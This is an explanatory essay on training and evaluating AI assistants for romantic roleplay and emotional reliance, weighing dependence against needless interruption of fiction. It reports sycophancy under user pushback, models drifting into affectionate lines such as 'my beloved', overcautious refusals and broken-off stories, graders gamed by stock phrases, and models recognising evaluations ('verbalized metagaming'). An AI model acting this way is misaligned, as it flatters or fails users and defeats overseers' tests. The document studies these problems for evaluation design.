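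Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude gave in more often when they did. Anthropic created fictional scenarios based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution.

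The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, because many things change between models. The work also concerned advice about people's lives, such as whether a user's texts to someone were clingy, rather than love for Claude. Still, the result suggests that training on one kind of conversation may carry over to others. If so, training a model to interrupt love stories could lead it to interrupt other kinds of conversation too.

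OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, and from previous conversations through short notes that the company keeps for a limited time. OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. The same kind of check is right for fiction, but the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

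There is also indirect evidence that training choices matter. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play users who became steadily more attached to eight assistants from four companies. On a scale from 0 to 3, the assistants' average scores for reinforcing that attachment ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Large and small models from the same company scored fairly similarly, so the researchers think the differences come from how companies train their models after the initial learning from text, not from model size. That is plausible, but companies also differ in the text they start with, and the researchers didn't retrain any model to test their explanation.

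### Learned judgement or a separate classifier

A company could also put a classifier in front of the assistant instead of changing the assistant's training. The classifier can pass a message to a more careful model, which is called routing, or add an instruction for the assistant to follow.

ChatGPT's mid-conversation model switches, which Nick Turley confirmed in September 2025, are an example of routing. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that the system decides message by message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't otherwise notify users of a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users couldn't turn the system off and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides".

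Asking a model which model it is may not work. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in a forum discussion that October, the answer can be wrong, and users should rely instead on a note that sometimes appears under a reply.

| | Judgement learned by the assistant | Classifier that switches models | Classifier that adds an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running cost | Little extra | A check on each message, and sometimes a slower model | A check on each message |
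| What the user may notice | A change in what the assistant says | A change of voice in the middle of a scene | A change in what the assistant says |
| How to correct a mistake | Retrain the assistant | Edit the policy or retrain the classifier | Edit the policy or retrain the classifier |

Some types of classifier are easier for a company to correct than others. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the written policy, so changing the policy means training it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take the policy as input alongside the conversation and generate reasoning about how it applies. If such a model flagged every conversation with an innkeeper character, staff could read its reasoning, add a sentence about roleplay to the policy, and test it again the same day.

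That flexibility takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of its total in some launches. To save time, it first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform one that reasons from a policy. Nobody seems to have published that many examples of romantic fiction mixed with real feeling.

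A model's learned judgement can be partly inspected. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies so that they can reason about the policies before answering, and staff can check that reasoning for mistakes. But correcting the model still requires retraining it and checking that nothing else got worse.

For the innkeeper's player, the model's learned judgement seems best, because the same reply has to respond to what she writes in brackets and keep Joss's voice. A classifier is more useful as a second check for immediate danger, where a company may need to change the policy quickly and the danger justifies an abrupt change of voice.

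### What could go wrong

A model may learn the wrong clue. If most stories in the training set contain quotation marks, it could learn that quotation marks mean fiction, and then treat a user who quotes their own text to the assistant as a novelist. This is an expectation, but there is evidence that superficial wording can change a reply. *EmoRSS* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was twice asked the same harmless question about writing a deceptive fictional narrative. It answered when the user claimed to feel calm, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user claimed to feel deeply distressed.

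Superficial wording can also affect graders' verdicts. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A model trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else. One precaution is to include conversations where the usual clues are misleading, such as a novelist who never uses quotation marks and a dependent user who writes in asterisks.

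The Llama example also illustrates the second risk, excessive caution. A refusal can never reinforce dependence, so a company that measures only dependence will count refusals as progress. The scale in the study by Singh and colleagues has this weakness as a training target, because it gives its best score to replies that keep a boundary and does not penalize unnecessary boundaries. One of the simulated users writes fiction, but the growing attachment is her own rather than a character's.

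Some writers think they have already seen this happen. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) complained that GPT-4o's scenes about guilt had become short and flat within a few turns. She scored them 4 out of 14, down from 14. Other users blamed routing, but none of them could show what had changed, so these reports are weak evidence about the cause.

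A model can be careful without refusing outright. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a partial answer. In a love story, a model might similarly write the scene but leave out a line telling the user to give up their friends.

Too little caution is also a risk, especially if the company wants the assistant to sound kind. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic. To produce warmer replies, the researchers asked for a tone that suggested "ongoing rapport" and for writing as if to a trusted friend. Such replies would suit Joss, but the man who cancelled on his sister might take them as a reason to stay in. Warmth and reinforcement therefore need separate scores, or training may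 improve one score at the expense of the other.

The effects of training can also fade during a long conversation. In the most intense condition that Singh and colleagues tested, two Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. In one longer trial, a Grok model called the user "my beloved" by the end. Joss could say that on any evening, so banning the words wouldn't help. The Claude results suggest that this drift isn't inevitable, at least over 12 exchanges.

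Advice about human relationships drifts similarly. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 prompts and found that both became more likely to accept the user's premises and moral stance as a conversation went on. The effect on moral stance was much smaller for Gemini.

Short matched pairs probably won't prevent drift over seven months of scenes. Some pairs should be long, and some should begin after the conversation has already gone wrong. Anthropic tests its models this way, by giving a new model part of a real conversation in which an older model was sycophantic, as if the new model had written those replies itself. Training on such conversations too would teach the model to recover, though long ones cost much more to generate and grade.

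A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. When Claude grades Claude, both may mistake the same love scene for real distress. Telling the grader which conversation is fiction prevents that error, but both could still treat a preachy reply as kind. If a related model also writes the training conversations, the lonely users in them may not write the way real lonely people do.

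Using a grader from another company helps, but graders can disagree or give too many replies the same score. Singh and colleagues used two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, which ranked the eight assistants in almost the same order. But their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between attached users and ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 gave 61% of replies a score of 1, for neutral, and rarely gave a 0. Training depends on which replies score higher than others, so it would hardly be affected if one grader were stricter by a constant amount. Giving most replies the same score is a bigger problem, because the model can't learn from those scores which replies are better. People should therefore grade a sample of replies themselves, including some roleplayers, who can tell when an interruption has ruined a scene.

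Finally, a model may learn to recognise the training conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Nobody has shown that this happens with romantic fiction. If it did, the model could respond perfectly to the invented users in training and still beg a real user to stay.

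## Testing whether the model gets it right

A company has to test its model on conversations it didn't use in training. The test should count two failures: encouraging someone's dependence and interrupting someone's story. OpenAI's published scores cover the first.

### What OpenAI measures

In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of "emotional reliance" to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes on its models. A grading model checks whether the tested model's reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that don't break them.

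OpenAI ran this test on two versions of ChatGPT's default model. The version from 15 August scored 0.507 and the version from 3 October scored 0.976, so failures fell from about 49 in 100 to about 2. Some of that improvement probably comes from OpenAI building the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, since almost any new model will look better on questions that the old one got wrong. OpenAI estimated that its October work cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, which is less than the 95% drop in failures on this test.

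OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both models scored slightly below their predecessors on a test of emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran live experiments in which different users got different models. The Thinking model did better than its predecessor in these experiments, with high statistical confidence, while the Instant model may have done worse. The two methods can disagree because the test mostly uses very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, and few real conversations are like that.

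By July 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users. In the tests for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a difficult simulated user talked with each model, and the conversation changed depending on the model's replies. The score is the share of all the model's messages that follow the policy.

| Model | Emotional reliance score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
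| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 |

Newer models don't always score higher, as the drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows. We also can't compare the 0.976 from October 2025 with these scores, because it comes from a different test. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards even when the test has the same name, since its policies, graders and data change.

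A per-message score can make a long conversation sound safer than it is. If 95.3% of messages are fine and the failures are independent, only about 38% of conversations with 20 replies would contain no failure. Failures probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the true share could be much higher, but we can't tell from the published score. For the innkeeper's player, who has had seven months of scenes, the per-conversation score matters more.

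A month later, OpenAI tested new default models for ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, against 0.989 for the model it replaced, which OpenAI judged largely comparable. The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in live experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. So even a clear change on the simulated test may not show up among real users.

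In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated emotional reliance test. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the GPT-5.6 models with the same names.

### Nobody counts the interrupted stories

None of these cards reports a score for wrongly interrupting fiction, so a model could do very well on the emotional reliance tests and still interrupt the novelist too often to be useful.

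OpenAI checks for excessive caution in general by comparing how safely its models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. It found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. It also acknowledged that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting misuse may reflect a tendency to refuse too much. The same concern applies to emotional reliance scores. But the general comparison pools many subjects, so a model's score could rise because it improved on chemistry questions, even if it got worse at love scenes.

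OpenAI restricts romantic roleplay for users under 18. Stepping out of a love scene is the correct reply to them, so a test would have to score their conversations separately.

Anthropic's test of new Claude models on real conversations in which an older model was sycophantic has a similar gap. It can show whether Claude recovers from flattering someone, but not whether it does so without ruining fiction. To show that, the test would also need to count the stories that Claude broke off.

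OpenAI already has a method that could produce this count. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI predicted that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The same procedure could measure how often the new model leaves the story in a sample of love scenes. However, it replaces only one reply, so it can't show what the user would have done next. Someone would also have to determine which conversations were really stories.

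### What counts as the right answer

To score a reply, a tester has to know what the user's situation was. Whoever writes an invented conversation decides this, but it may not be clear from the transcript of a real one. Nguyen and colleagues say that they can't infer users' underlying psychological states from conversations, and that they miss any harm a user never mentions. If the user playing the innkeeper says that nothing else gets her to sleep, a reader can label the remark correctly and still not know whether it is true.

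Testers usually rely on people's judgements instead, and measure how far those people agree. Nguyen and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two coders each apply a label to 50 out of 1,000 messages. If they chose at random, they would disagree on roughly 95 messages. An alpha of 0.76 means they disagree on about 23, so they share about 39 of their 50 labels. Their raw agreement looks better, at almost 98%, because most of the messages they agree on are ones that neither of them labelled.

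The study's median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 behaviours and harms for which the researchers could calculate it. Of these, 34 reached at least 0.60 and 12 exceeded 0.80. The median was slightly higher for harms (0.78) than for behaviours (0.73).

Nguyen and colleagues also report a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which seems too low for those alphas. For a yes-or-no label, chance disagreement can't be much above 50%, so if pairs of coders agreed 76.5% of the time, alpha would be at most about 0.53. The raw figure probably uses a stricter definition of agreement or a narrower set of messages, perhaps those that at least one coder had labelled.

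The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These figures are also raw agreement, so we can't compare them directly with an alpha of 0.76. They would correspond to an alpha of roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians called half of the replies desirable, and only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they called 80% desirable.

The coders seem to have agreed more, which isn't surprising. They were five of the paper's authors, and they had practised together on five transcripts and clarified their guidelines before they started. They also had an easier question, since deciding whether a message claims that the AI is irreplaceable takes less judgement than deciding what a good reply would be. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, though, because five careful readers could all mistake the same love scene for a real confession.

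Where experts disagree about a reply, a test shouldn't be scored as if there were one right answer. It could accept either of two replies, or leave the case out of the main score and report it separately. Otherwise, a model might lose points for a reply that 40% of the clinicians favored.

### Simulated users and companionship benchmarks

Simulated conversations are cheap, private and repeatable. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 conversations. These covered 16 chatbot behaviours, such as claiming emotions or a personal bond with the user, in each of seven uses, such as small talk and asking for facts, with 20 conversations for each combination.

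Their most useful idea for us was to keep the opening messages fixed. They wrote 20 for each use and gave the same 20 to every version of the chatbot, so differences between conversations came mostly from the chatbot's behaviour rather than from different users. They also had to work hard to make the affection realistic, because most of their prompts couldn't get the chatbot to use words like "dear" and "honey" at a natural rate. Anyone simulating seven months with Joss could have the same problem.

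The researchers then asked 628 people in the US, and later 3,646 people in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria, to rate the conversations. Companionship behaviours made people like and trust the chatbots less and, in the larger study, see them as less humanlike. The raters were reading someone else's chat, where pet names are often embarrassing, which may explain why they reacted so differently from the many companion users who are devoted to their chatbots. A stranger's dislike of Joss's lines is therefore weak evidence of what they mean to the player.

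A simulation like this can show whether a chosen behaviour appears and how outsiders react to it, but not whether a real user is attached or what the behaviour does to them over time. The conversations lasted only four, six or eight turns, and Anthis and colleagues didn't try to match the mix of conversations people really have. Writing fiction wasn't one of the seven uses.

Benchmarks for companionship behaviour have a related limit. The one by Singh and colleagues can rank assistants on a known situation, because the researchers decided in advance which simulated users were attached. But it doesn't penalise unnecessary boundaries, so it can't show whether an assistant would impose them on the novelist.

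### Asking the users

Questionnaires capture the user's own experience more directly. Chen and colleagues used their interviews to build one, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Its 20 items cover four parts of a bond: how real the AI's feelings seem, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The researchers tested it on 673 users in China and found that its scores were reliable and that the statistics supported the division into four parts.

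HAABI could help check a detector of attachment, since people the detector flags should score higher than people it doesn't. But HAABI measures the strength of a bond, not damage, so someone who sincerely loves an assistant and still goes out with friends might score high. A roleplayer who isn't attached could also score high if she answered the romantic items according to what her character does.

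The questionnaire also needs testing with other groups. The 52 people whose interviews shaped it were all aged 18 to 35, and 45 of them were women. Older men, for example, may describe their bond with a chatbot quite differently.

Linking questionnaires to chats is more informative than using either alone. Nguyen and colleagues studied transcripts from people who had taken part in an earlier survey of 303 adults about their attachment to Replika or Character.AI. Of the 303, 167 agreed to donate their chats, and 130 gave usable ones. The researchers based their labels on the chats alone. Comparing those labels with the survey answers would show whether people who write like attached users also say they are attached.

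Phang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for about 400 surveyed ChatGPT users who mostly chatted in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and support-seeking more often than the others did. This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real at the group level, though the sample included only people who chose to answer a pop-up survey.

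Even linked data can't show whether a particular line was sincere unless someone asks about it. A survey at the end of the month might show that the innkeeper's player feels attached to Joss, but not whether she was speaking for herself or in character when she wrote "don't leave me tonight."

### The 28-day trial

None of these methods shows what an assistant does to people. To find out, researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants and compare how they are doing afterwards. In one such trial, Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished.

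The researchers had participants use text, a voice with a warm and engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one. Participants also received daily personal topics (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), daily practical topics (such as budgeting), or no set topic. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

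On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising less. The other results were mixed:

- After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text. With longer use, the distant voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.
- People with personal topics were lonelier than those with no set topic, but less dependent. These differences faded with longer use.
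- People who started out with high dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text.
- People who used ChatGPT the most tended to become more dependent and to socialise less.

The last result is the easiest to misread as cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month might talk to it more and see friends less, without either causing the other. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation.

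Adjusting for time spent can also hide part of an effect. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest users. If a warm voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer does some harm, comparing people with equal hours leaves out that harm. A company choosing a voice needs to know the total effect, including any harm from longer use.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Four weeks may be too short, the outcomes are self-reported, and assigned topics and voices differ from natural use. No group avoided chatbots altogether, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT made people less lonely or they would have felt better anyway. Dependence and problematic use were first measured at the end of the first week, so the study missed any earlier change. More than 60% of recruits didn't complete the study, which could bias the results if people who disliked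 the chatbot were more likely to leave.

The trial also didn't compare people writing fiction with people speaking for themselves. Its design is still the best one to follow here, because the trial measured what happened to people, not just what the assistant wrote.

### A test for both mistakes

A better test could start with sets of four conversations that share the same romantic message and cover the four situations in our first table. The company can also test with the matched pairs we described for training, as long as it keeps the test conversations out of the training data. Novelists, roleplayers and people who have depended on a chatbot should write the test conversations.

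| Who sends the message | The assistant fails if it |
| --- | --- |
| A novelist, for a character | Leaves the story or asks whether she is all right |
| A roleplayer who adds that nothing else gets her to sleep | Ignores what she added, or ends the scene to answer it |
| Someone with a full life who loves the assistant | Claims to love them back, or treats them as unwell |
| A man who keeps cancelling on his sister | Encourages him to stay, ignores the sister or turns cold |

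The company should publish a separate error rate for each row, because in a single average, excellent results with novelists could hide failures with dependent users. The company should also report how often the model gets both halves of a pair right, such as the novelist and the man with the sister. A model that treats everyone as a novelist would get half of the individual conversations right but none of the pairs.

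The test needs a few hundred sets to be useful. With 400 novelists and an observed error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5% would take about 435 separate conversations for each model.

Some test conversations should run for hundreds of messages. One version could put the important clue, such as the remark about sleep, in the last message, and another could put it 200 messages earlier, to check whether the model still takes it into account. Other versions could begin after an older model has begged the user to stay. The test should score individual replies and also count the conversations with no failures.

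The test should also cover several languages. Nguyen and colleagues studied English speakers, Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, and Chen and colleagues worked in China, so we know little about everyone else. Native speakers should write the test conversations for each language instead of translating English ones, because languages differ in how people show affection and in how roleplayers mark a remark outside the story.

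The relationships should vary too. People also get attached to imaginary mothers, friends and mentors, and a test that included only lovers would miss these attachments. Testers should also swap the characters' sexes and leave everything else the same. If the model interrupts love stories between two men more often than love stories between a man and a woman, that is a serious fault, even if its average score is good.

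Several people should grade a sample of the replies, including clinicians for the dependent users and roleplayers for the stories, and the company should publish the graders' alpha, a measure of how well they agree. It should also check whether the model detects that it is being tested. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that it was treating the task as a possible evaluation in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the traffic being simulated. If this also happens with love stories, good scores on invented conversations may not carry over to real ones.

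The last part of the test needs real users who have agreed to take part. Soon after a romantic conversation, the company could ask whether the words were the user's own, a character's or a bit of both. The user's answer would be much better evidence than a stranger's reading of the chat. After one month and again after six, the company could ask about sleep, missed plans and whether the user has tried to cut down. HAABI could measure the bond separately, so that affection alone doesn't count as a bad outcome.

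Researchers could test whether check-ins help by randomly giving some of these users an assistant that asks brief questions outside the story and others one that doesn't. Phang and colleagues think people should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which seems right here, even though the people most worried about losing a character may say no. Anyone who reports being in danger should get support, whichever group they are in.

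Researchers would have to recruit dependent users specifically. If 5% of 2,539 recruits were dependent and people dropped out at the same rate as in the 28-day trial, only about 49 would remain, split between the two groups. Recruiting through forums where people discuss quitting would find more of them, though those users may differ from people who have never thought of quitting. Researchers should also follow up with people who stop using the assistant, because someone who leaves after a check-in might be angry that it ruined the story or might be spending more time with family.
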